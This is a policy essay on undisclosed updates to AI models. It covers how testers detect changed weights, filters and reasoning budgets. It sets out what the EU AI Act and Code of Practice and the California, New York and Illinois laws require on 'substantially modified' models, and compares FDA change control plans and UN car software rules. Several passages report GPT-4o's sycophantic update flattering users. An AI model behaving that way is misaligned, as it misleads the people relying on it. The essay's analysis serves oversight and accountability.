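If a provider replaced the weights behind an API name today without listing the change in its changelog, someone already monitoring that name would have a good chance of noticing within a few days. This requires an API that returns log-probabilities or shows the first words the model writes. Hosts of open-weight models meet this requirement most often. For closed models, it depends on the company and on whether the model's reasoning is visible.

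Monitoring has to start before the change. A tester who begins in May can't detect a swap made in April, because they have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. For the same reason, nobody could have used these methods to find Fable 5's hidden filter, which was there from launch.

Changes to chat apps are harder to catch. People who use ChatGPT or the Grok account on X can't set the temperature or see log-probabilities. None of the seven developers with chatbots on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard disclosed which dated model version their chatbot used. Unless someone regularly tests the app itself, a new system prompt that makes the chatbot slightly more willing to discuss self-harm could go unnoticed for months.

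If a changelog left out a change to a safety filter, outsiders would have difficulty detecting that change even through an API. The letter "x" won't set off a biology filter, so a tester would have to keep sending biology questions and see which ones the filter blocked. Some of those questions would look dangerous, so the provider might restrict the tester's account. If the change applied only to certain countries or types of account, the tester would also need accounts of each kind. Ristea and Mavroudis used one American account, which was right for measuring change over time but couldn't reveal differences between users.

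Tests that read one token also reveal little about how long a model reasons. To detect a cut like the one to GPT-5.6 Sol, a tester could give the model the same hard problems every day and record how many reasoning tokens the API reports.

None of these methods would correct a misleading changelog entry. A test on 28 May could have confirmed that GPT-5.5 Instant had changed on the date OpenAI gave, but someone would have had to rerun the safety tests to learn that the update affected more than style.

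Even when a test exposes a gap in a log, the provider may not explain it. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes to their models. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

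## What AI laws and codes require when a model is updated

The European Commission can require a provider to explain why its model seems to have changed, while outside testers can only ask. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models offered in the EU, get access to them and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine companies. California requires a public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of one of the largest models, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same trigger.

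None of these rules requires a public changelog entry for every change. They apply only to a *material change*, one large enough to require notice or new tests, and the developer is usually the first to judge whether an update qualifies.

### One model through many updates

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents up to date, with some exemptions for open-source models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request one set at any time. The other set goes to companies that build the model into their own products. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this second set covers the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. The list doesn't mention safety test results.

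In the Heron 2 example, the hospital might receive these documents if it built its own assistant on the model, but not if its staff used the developer's chatbot. The university group that ran the original test would not receive them.

The Act has stricter rules for models with *systemic risk*, which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

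These duties apply to each model, so it matters whether an update creates a new one. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as "part of the same model's lifecycle". If OpenAI made all its versions of GPT-4o from one pretraining run, they were one model under the guidelines. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has a different architecture from V4 Flash, so it is presumably a new model, even though customers can still reach it under the old name.

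On this reading, a developer must keep assessing a model's risks for as long as the model is available, but an update doesn't by itself start the procedure for a new model, however much it changes the model's answers. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a developer could argue that a newly retrained version of one still qualifies for that deadline. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether that is right.

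A company that modifies someone else's model counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A host that compresses an open model and serves it under the original name would almost never reach that threshold.

### When the EU's code requires a new report

Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its transparency chapter commit to keeping their model documentation up to date, as the Act already requires (European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*). The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more specific about updates.

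Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer that follows the safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains the system prompt, the test results, a description of each version on the market and an argument that the risks are acceptable. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold.

The developer must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its argument "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. They also include serious incidents and developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests.

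If the developer caused the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. The developer must send the new report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. It can take up to 15 more business days if the office believes it is acting in good faith and receives an interim report.

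When a change is accidental, as when xAI restored Grok's retired instructions, the Code gives the developer "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. This is sensible, since developers can't assess a change before release if they don't know they are making it.

The AI Office therefore gets a lot of information, but the public may get very little. Developers publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Each updated report needs a changelog with a version number, a date and the reasons for the update, but this is a history of the document, like the logs in OpenAI's system cards. Outsiders can't compare successive reports, as the AI Office can, to see how the model's versions differ.

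The trigger also concerns rising risk, whereas an old safety score can become too high or too low. When GPT-5.5 Instant became better at handling sexual content involving minors in May 2026, earlier tests of that behaviour went out of date, but it would be odd to say the improvement undermined the case for the model's safety. The temporary cut to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning is a similar case, because the Code's example is an increase in computing power rather than a reduction.

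A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring developers to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models every six months, even if nothing has undermined their safety argument. They can skip a report if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Leading developers now release models so often that the second exception could cover many of these reports.

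The "similarly safe or safer" exception also removes the duty to publish a summary. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, called this provision "pretty broad ranging". To use the exception, a developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

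That last condition depends on what the developer has tested. When OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it could truthfully have said that it had measured no increase. It is also arguable whether sycophancy would count as a systemic risk. The Code requires every signatory to consider weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions public mental health only as an example of what developers should draw on when they look for further risks.

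The Code may help outside testers more than it helps readers. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Approved evaluators could use this access to tell whether a change in behaviour came from the model or its filters.

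### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, comes closer to a public changelog. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with," releasing a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the operations used in any later fine-tuning.

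The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card. An older California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data when they release a substantial modification of a generative AI system.

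Anyone can read the transparency report required by California's SB 53 the day a new version comes out, so the hospital wouldn't have to wait for a regulator to tell it about a change. But the law doesn't require new tests for each modified version; the developer summarises whatever assessments its own safety framework calls for.

The required contents also don't include a snapshot name or any other version identifier, so a developer could comply fully and still leave readers unable to match the results to a model name in its API.

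SB 53 covers only very large harms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If an update made a chatbot worse at answering people who are considering suicide, the developer wouldn't have to include that result.

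Developers can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Redaction would let a company report a confidential filter change without publishing instructions for bypassing it.

The act doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer must follow that framework, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

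Letting developers write the definition has some advantages. They know their own systems well, and once they publish a precise rule, outsiders can check whether they follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. But a precise rule is easier to break, so a developer that promises a report whenever refusals fall by three percentage points takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises a report whenever it judges a change to be significant.

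By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of the act's definitions, including "frontier model", but it doesn't have to review the term "substantially modified". Anthropic used the same wording in its proposal for transparency rules, under which developers would keep published system cards "updated if models are substantially modified".

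### The New York and Illinois versions

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and lawmakers passed the amendments she had negotiated in early 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act copies California's framework requirements and requires a matching transparency report. As in California, the report is required when a developer releases a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Large developers must also describe how they apply that phrase, as they do in California (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

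New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. These deadlines apply to incidents, so they don't require developers to disclose an update that has caused no visible problem.

New York also has a way to settle what "substantially modified" means. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking authority, and IRMI reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. If the office defined the phrase, its definition could matter well beyond New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws already set a national standard in practice, because developers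 offer the same models everywhere.

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it requires developers to publish transparency reports before releasing "new or substantially modified frontier models", and the reports must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers can publish the report at the same time as the release, and have 30 days to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later.

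### Three changes to Heron 2

Suppose that Heron 2 is large enough for all these rules to apply, and that its developer is a large company that follows the EU code. In one month the developer makes three changes:

- It retrains the weights, as in the earlier example, and the model refuses fewer requests for help with poisons.
- It adds "Answer directly and don't lecture" to the system prompt, without running any tests.
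- It loosens the biology filter to reduce false alarms, and the filter now catches 90 of 100 dangerous test requests instead of 97.

| Change | EU code: full assessment before release? | California, New York and Illinois: public report by release? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Probably yes, if the refusal rate was part of the safety argument | Open: probably yes, but it depends on the developer's criteria |
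| One-line prompt edit | Open: only if it materially weakens the safety argument, and nobody has tested that | Open: probably no, unless the developer's criteria cover prompts |
| Loosened filter | Open: probably yes if the argument relied on the filter, but the Code sets no figure for a material drop | Open: the weights are the same, and the trigger doesn't mention filters |

The state laws leave more unsettled, partly because it's unclear whether a prompt or filter is part of the "model". SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which could include both. But a frontier model must also be a foundation model, "trained on a broad data set", which describes the weights much better than a filter in front of them. The act mentions fine-tuning alongside "other material modifications" when it explains how to count computing power, but it doesn't specify whether a material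 modification is also a substantial one.

The EU code is clearer about filters. It treats versions with different safeguards as one model, and the developer must describe their differences in the Model Report. The report must also include the system prompt, but the developer doesn't have to submit a new report every time the prompt is edited, so the AI Office could have an old copy for months.

If the developer decided that the retraining was substantial, the hospital could find a new public report in time to question the university's study. But it might not find a report on the changes to the prompt or the filter. If the hospital repeated the test through the chatbot and got a different result, the retraining report wouldn't show how much those two changes had contributed.

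### Oversight in proportion to the update

Classifying updates by type can make these thresholds less vague. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, summarises a study by the think tank The Future Society. The researchers analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025, and sorted the updates into eight types. They compared these types with the sources of systemic risk in the AI Act and a version of the EU code.

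They found that 61.1 percent of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features, improving capabilities or making a model available in more places. Only 4.8 percent focused on safety and security. On average, updated models were 10.2 percent more accurate than at launch on graduate-level questions and 32.3 percent more accurate on mathematical reasoning.

The 61.1 percent figure covers a very broad category and measures only potential, so it doesn't show that most updates made models more dangerous. The study was also limited to changes that companies had logged, so it can't show how many silent updates there were or whether they were riskier.

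The post proposes comprehensive risk assessments for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms. Its examples include longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's Le Chat, and the Gemini app for iPhones. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simpler assessment or none, and regulators would encourage safety improvements. The post also recommends standard public documentation for all model changes, clear thresholds for new assessments, and monitoring how updates affect behaviour.

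If all the potentially riskier updates in the study had needed a comprehensive assessment, each of the five companies would have had to do roughly one a month. Companies of their size may be able to manage that, but a comprehensive assessment seems excessive for an update like the release of an iPhone app, which could bring in many new users without changing the model's answers.

The harder problem is that a developer has to classify an update before knowing its effects. Going by OpenAI's release notes, the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant were minor, so this proposal might not have required a full assessment of either.

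Safety improvements also need testing. Someone who saw only the self-harm result for OpenAI's June update to GPT-5.5 Instant would have classed it as an update to encourage, even though the model's score on sexual content involving minors had fallen.

Another measure in the EU code is a better starting point. Under it, developers run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance, and broaden the assessment if the results call for it. They could run a small set of tests on every update and use the results to decide how much more testing it needs. This would probably have flagged the change in GPT-5.5 Instant, but it would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy unless OpenAI had included a test for it.

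### Who decides which changes matter

The main objection to letting developers set their own reporting thresholds is that developers have an interest in reporting less. A report takes work, may reveal a worse result and can create legal liability. Journals face the same conflict of interest when they decide which corrections are minor.

Developers can also underreport in good faith. OpenAI would not have had to report the GPT-4o update under a rule based on what it expected the update to do, but might have had to under a rule based on measured results.

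Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer must report any update that lowers its model's refusal rate by at least three percentage points. It makes six updates that each lower the rate by two points, taking it from 97 to 85 percent in total. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never has to report anything, but if it compares each with the last published result, it has to report the second update, when the rate reaches 93 percent.

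The EU code handles model updates fairly well because it requires the developer to ask whether the argument in its existing report still holds. The California act doesn't specify whether a "substantially modified version" means modified since the previous update or since the last transparency report. A developer could settle this with one sentence in its framework, and readers who rely on published evaluations should want changes to be measured from the last report.

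Requiring developers to report every change has drawbacks. If a developer adjusted its prompts, filters and routing three times a day, it would publish more than 1,000 entries a year, and a hospital looking for the one that affected poison requests might miss it. Staff would also spend time on paperwork that they could have spent testing safeguards. However, excessive reporting is still mostly a hypothetical problem for AI changelogs. With GPT-4o, Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol, people complained about missing or vague entries.

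Delayed repairs are a more serious danger, but they come from requiring developers to finish an assessment or get approval before they act. A dated log entry needn't delay a repair. The EU code doesn't require an advance assessment when a developer blocks a newly discovered jailbreak, as long as the fix doesn't undermine the existing safety argument, so the developer could make the repair at once and test for side effects the next day.

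Much of the dispute therefore comes from treating notice and testing as a single duty. A developer could log every change automatically, run quick tests on most of them, and do a full assessment when the quick test results or the nature of the change warranted it. Readers could get alerts only about changes that affected a published result. None of the four jurisdictions requires this combination, although the EU code covers most of the testing and the OECD.AI proposal includes the public documentation.

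### Keeping audits current

Outsiders still need a way to check whether a developer applies its threshold honestly. The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California's final act does not require audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required them every year from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

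The Illinois auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which can't depend on the findings (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and identifies any material deviations (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The law also has rules on publishing the results.

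With that access, an auditor could compare the developer's internal record of updates with its public reports, which outside testers can't do. If the internal record showed 40 retrained versions and the developer had reported two, the auditor could ask how the developer had classified the other 38. But the audit is about compliance, so an auditor could find that the developer had fully complied even if its definition of "substantially modified" was very weak.

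An annual audit also goes out of date. Suppose an auditor finishes work on 1 March 2028 and the developer retrains its model on 15 March. Any test results in the audit then apply to an earlier version, and the next auditor may not look at the retraining for almost a year. The auditor could at least record the deployed configuration behind each finding so that later readers could check it against an update log. The developer could agree to call the auditor back after certain changes, or give the auditor continuous access to its internal record of updates.

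An audit of a company's methods should stay valid longer than a test of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advocates rigorous outside assessment of the safety and security practices at leading AI companies. If an auditor finds that a developer reliably tests and logs every update, retraining the model doesn't make that finding obsolete. The finding becomes doubtful if the developer changes its procedures or stops following them.

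The state laws already require something like a changelog for a developer's procedures. If the developer in the example materially changed its published framework on 1 April, it would have until 1 May to publish the new version and justify the change. Readers of the March audit could then see that the auditor had examined the old framework. But the developer would not have to disclose or justify the model's retraining on 15 March if it decided that the retraining wasn't substantial.

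## Medical devices and cars: approved products that keep changing

A developer covered by the state AI laws writes its own rule for which updates need a public report. Makers of medical devices and cars also classify their own updates, but a regulator has usually examined the limits or the process they use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a list of future changes to a device along with the device. Under a United Nations regulation, carmakers must check whether a software update affects a car's approval before they install it.

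### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers normally have to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This slows improvements to software that learns from data. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make any change that follows the plan without filing a new submission.

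In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, the agency recommends three parts for AI-enabled devices:

1. The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance each should achieve.
2. The *modification protocol* covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the pass mark for each test.
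3. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Every change has to keep the device within its intended use. If a new version misses a pass mark because of the planned change, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

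One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) doesn't fall by more than a fixed margin. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original detects 90 percent of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. A retrained version that detects 89 percent passes if it clearly produces fewer false alarms and the statistics rule out a drop in sensitivity of more than 3 points. The maker then updates the label, tells users and files the results.

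In a second scenario, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this. The plan has no tests for prediction, so the maker needs a new submission, even though the monitor performs its original task as well as before.

The FDA also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. This would stop a developer from weakening a model like Heron 2 through a series of small changes that each pass when compared with the previous version.

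### Fibresolve's second version

Imvaria's program Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024. On 7 November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan for changing it, with a public table of three permitted changes. Imvaria can alter the model's architecture, add training data, or add inputs besides the scan, such as the patient's age. For each change, the table lists the reason, the tests, the possible benefits and the risks. The new version must perform about as well as the previous one, judged by the statistical standards used for the original clearance.

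Imvaria has since used the plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that combines the old model with a new one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If a patient's lung capacity is missing, the program runs the old model alone.

They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version detected 34 of the 83 cases and the second detected 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the program does not flag, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent.

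The protocol allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and the interval for specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. The second version therefore passed easily, but both intervals include zero, so the test doesn't establish that it is better than the first.

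A doctor who relied on the first version's results can conclude that the update probably made little difference on patients like these, and certainly didn't make the program much worse. Readers of OpenAI's note about the May update to GPT-5.5 Instant had no basis for a similar conclusion until the scores came out 70 days later.

But the evidence for the update has the same weaknesses as the evidence for the original. FDA had warned in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that the 300 patients' scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. It also disagreed with how the original study measured success, and required Imvaria to run another study on modern scans after the product went on sale. Testing the second version on the old scans made the comparison fair but couldn't resolve those doubts. Reusing one set of patients also lets a maker favour versions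 that happen to do well on those patients' scans.

The margin is wide, too. A loss of 10 points would mean missing about eight more of the 83 cases. The FDA's public table doesn't include the margin, and readers learned it from the paper, whose authors include Imvaria's chief executive. (The paper dates the plan to the original authorisation, but the FDA's clearance describes it as a later addition.)

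Most AI devices still don't have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where makers can test a new version on stored images.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares AI governance systems, calls change plans the "standout innovation" of the FDA's approach, but considers the agency's review before sale stronger than its monitoring afterwards. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) also objects that current guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety over time, and proposes that makers keep showing that a device's accuracy and risks remain within set limits.

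### What patients and doctors can see

The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, and its database entry for Fibresolve (FDA, 2025) shows that the device has an authorised plan. The agency recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, the tests and how users will hear about updates. As the maker carries out changes, it should list them on the device's label, along with the current performance and, for example, a version history. The FDA sees the full protocol, but the maker can keep trade secrets out of the public documents. The maker normally keeps the detailed records of each change in its files.

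When an update causes harm, the maker may have to recall it. In early 2024, version 2.7 of an iPhone app for Tandem insulin pumps crashed and restarted repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and reported 224 injuries and no deaths as of 15 April. The recall notice listed the exact version at fault and the version that fixed it, which many AI release notes don't do, although this wasn't an AI update made under a change plan.

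### Software updates in cars

In much of the world, an authority approves a type of car before the maker can sell it. The maker has to meet separate UN regulations on steering, braking and other functions. If it changes the steering software in cars it has already sold, the approval may no longer describe them.

UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force on 22 January 2021, deals with this problem (*UN Regulation No 156*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). Before a carmaker can get a vehicle type approved, it has to pass an audit of its *software update management system*, the process by which it plans, checks and records updates. *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis, explains that the carmaker must always be able to show which software each vehicle type is running and whether a given update affects the approval.

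The maker also assigns identification numbers, called RXSWINs, to software that matters for approval. The certification company UL gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation No. 79. The number begins with "RX79", and the rest identifies the version of the steering software. Inspectors can read the number from the car to check whether the steering still has approval.

Suppose a carmaker plans two updates, one to change the colours of the map and one to make the lane-keeping system steer more sharply. The map change doesn't affect any approval, so the maker records its assessment and releases the update. For the steering update, the maker has to check whether the car still matches what the authority approved under Regulation No. 79. If it doesn't, the maker applies for an extension of the approval or a new one, and gives the software a new RX79 number. The maker also records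 the versions and settings of the approved systems before and after the update. UL notes that the maker must be able to restore the earlier software if the installation fails.

An extension doesn't automatically determine what happens to cars already on the road. In meeting slides, Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis distinguished type approval from national registration law, and called for countries to harmonise their laws so that makers could send updates that affect approval to cars already registered.

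Owners get much less information than the authorities. Before an over-the-air update, the maker must be able to tell owners the update's purpose and any changes to the car's functions. The records behind the update are for officials, and according to *What is R156?*, by the brake manufacturer Haldex, makers provide evidence for approvals, market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections. The regulation doesn't require a public log of every update.

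An RXSWIN is still more useful than the fingerprints OpenAI's API returned, which kept changing without showing whether a model's behaviour had changed too. The regulation requires a new RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extension or a new approval, so an inspector can tell from a new number that the change was significant.

Even a careful check before release can miss a fault. In October 2021, Tesla sent an update to US drivers who were testing its driver-assistance software. Some cars then gave false collision warnings or braked unexpectedly, because two chips could lose contact after the car woke from standby. Tesla withdrew the update, released a corrected version within about a day, and filed a recall of 11,704 cars with the US road safety regulator. The United States doesn't use type approval, so Regulation No. 156 didn't apply. In a country that applies it, Tesla would have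 had to assess the update's effect on braking before release. It could still have missed a fault that appeared only after standby, just as Anthropic's tests missed the bug in resumed Claude Code sessions.

### Deciding before release instead of recording afterwards

From a public changelog, the hospital using Heron 2 could have learned only that the university's 97 percent refusal rate was out of date.

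Suppose instead that a regulator had authorised Heron 2 with a change plan that required every version to refuse at least 95 percent of a fixed set of requests about poisons. The retrained version refused 82 percent, so the developer couldn't have released it. The hospital wouldn't know the exact refusal rate of the model its staff were using on a given day, but it could rely on the 95 percent minimum.

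Unlike the university's study, which covered one version, the minimum applies to every version, so readers can use it without knowing which version they have. They do have to trust the developer to follow the plan. The minimum is also less detailed, because a version that refuses 95 percent and one that refuses 99.9 percent both pass.

A plan could also have blocked OpenAI's June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant. On sexual content involving minors, the model scored 0.829 at launch, 0.991 after the May update and 0.939 after the June one. If a plan had allowed a loss of up to three points (a hypothetical margin), the June version would have passed against the launch version but failed against the May one. If OpenAI had followed the FDA's recommendation to test against both, it would have had to hold the update back.

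Yet blocking the update would also have held back its large improvement on self-harm. OpenAI might have found a way to keep one improvement without losing the other, but that could have taken weeks. A regulator writing the plan would have had to decide in advance how much of one kind of safety to give up for another.

### Could this work for general-purpose models?

Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one kind of scan. People use a chatbot for coding, homework, medical advice and companionship, so it has no comparable intended use. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, encountered a milder form of this problem at a workshop in February 2026. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants worried that broad descriptions of a device's purpose make significant changes harder to identify. If the purpose already covers "all patients",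 for example, it's unclear whether adding a new group of patients counts as a change. Participants also wanted guidance on when a series of small updates adds up to a new product.

Testing is also harder. If a version that is good enough had a 5 percent chance of failing each of 40 independent safety tests, it would fail at least one about 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). A regulator could make each test more lenient, but the tests would then miss more real losses in safety.

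Developers often use another language model to score the answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans has no validation thresholds for these judges. If a judge helps choose an update, the paper proposes that developers document a separate clinical evaluation of the change. Otherwise they may select the version the judge scores highest, even if it isn't clinically better.

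The FDA hasn't settled how to handle these problems even within medicine. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The agency published a discussion paper on such devices in August 2026. Its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. That trade would bring its approach closer to how AI developers already release models, and would rely more on the monitoring that critics consider the weaker half of the system.

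The car regulation suggests a more modest approach. Approval covers only listed functions of a car's software, such as steering and braking, so the maker can redesign the map as often as it likes without permission. A regulator of AI models could similarly choose a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or encouragement of suicide, and set a minimum test result for each. Developers could change everything else freely, provided they ran those tests on every update that might affect the results.

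Such a plan could even speed up urgent repairs. It could authorise developers in advance to tighten a filter against a new jailbreak after a short automated test, with fuller testing to follow. A developer that found a jailbreak at the weekend wouldn't have to wait until Monday for official approval.

The list would still leave out dangers that nobody had foreseen. A plan written for GPT-4o in early 2025 would probably have had no pass mark for sycophancy, because OpenAI didn't have a deployment test for it. The regulator could add one after the failure, but it would apply only to later updates. Car designers face surprises too, but they know what a brake is supposed to do and can measure whether it does it. For many uses of a chatbot, people haven't agreed on what it should do or how to measure whether it does it.

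Advance approval looks more practical for a product with a narrow purpose, even if a general-purpose model runs inside it. A company could define the purpose of an assistant that summarises patient records and agree on tests with the regulator. But the assistant would depend on a model that another company might change. The FDA's paper lists limited visibility into these outside models as a risk, according to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The agency also asks how to handle updates to them, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

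One idea in the paper is for model developers to give the FDA a confidential file about a model, which device makers could then refer to. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

A device maker that built its assistant on an alias such as chat-latest couldn't promise to test every change before it reached patients, because OpenAI can point the alias to a different model at any time. The maker would need a snapshot and a contract requiring advance notice of changes to the filters and routing around it. Even Anthropic's promise to leave snapshots unchanged doesn't cover those changes.

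## Where the comparison with journal corrections holds and where it fails

Journals are in some ways a closer comparison for AI developers than companies that make heart monitors or steering software. A regulator can inspect those companies' records, but most AI updates and most changes to scientific papers get no such inspection. Silent changes mislead people who rely on papers and people who rely on models in much the same way. But models differ from texts in some ways that limit how much readers could learn from a changelog.

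### What papers and models have in common

A corrected paper and an updated AI model both keep their names, so nothing prompts the people who rely on them to look again. The publisher or developer that makes the change also controls the record of it, and that record can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest.

Outsiders then find out mostly by luck, as Aquarius did with the replaced figure and ChatGPT users did with GPT-4o's flattery. Repeated automated tests make finding changes to models depend less on luck. Papers would be even easier to check this way, because a program could download an article every week and compare the files exactly.

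### Keeping the old version

Much of the evidence against the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology* came from old PDFs on ResearchGate. A PDF from 2016 has not changed since, so a reader can compare it with the current version and ask questions nobody thought of at the time.

People who use a closed model never have a copy of it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, its users there kept only the answers they had saved. If the university group kept Heron 2's 1,000 replies from 3 March, it could later count how many of the refusals still gave away something useful about poisons. But it couldn't ask the March version any new questions. If someone discovered in May that Heron 2 answers the same requests when they are in Welsh, nobody outside the company could find out whether the March version did too.

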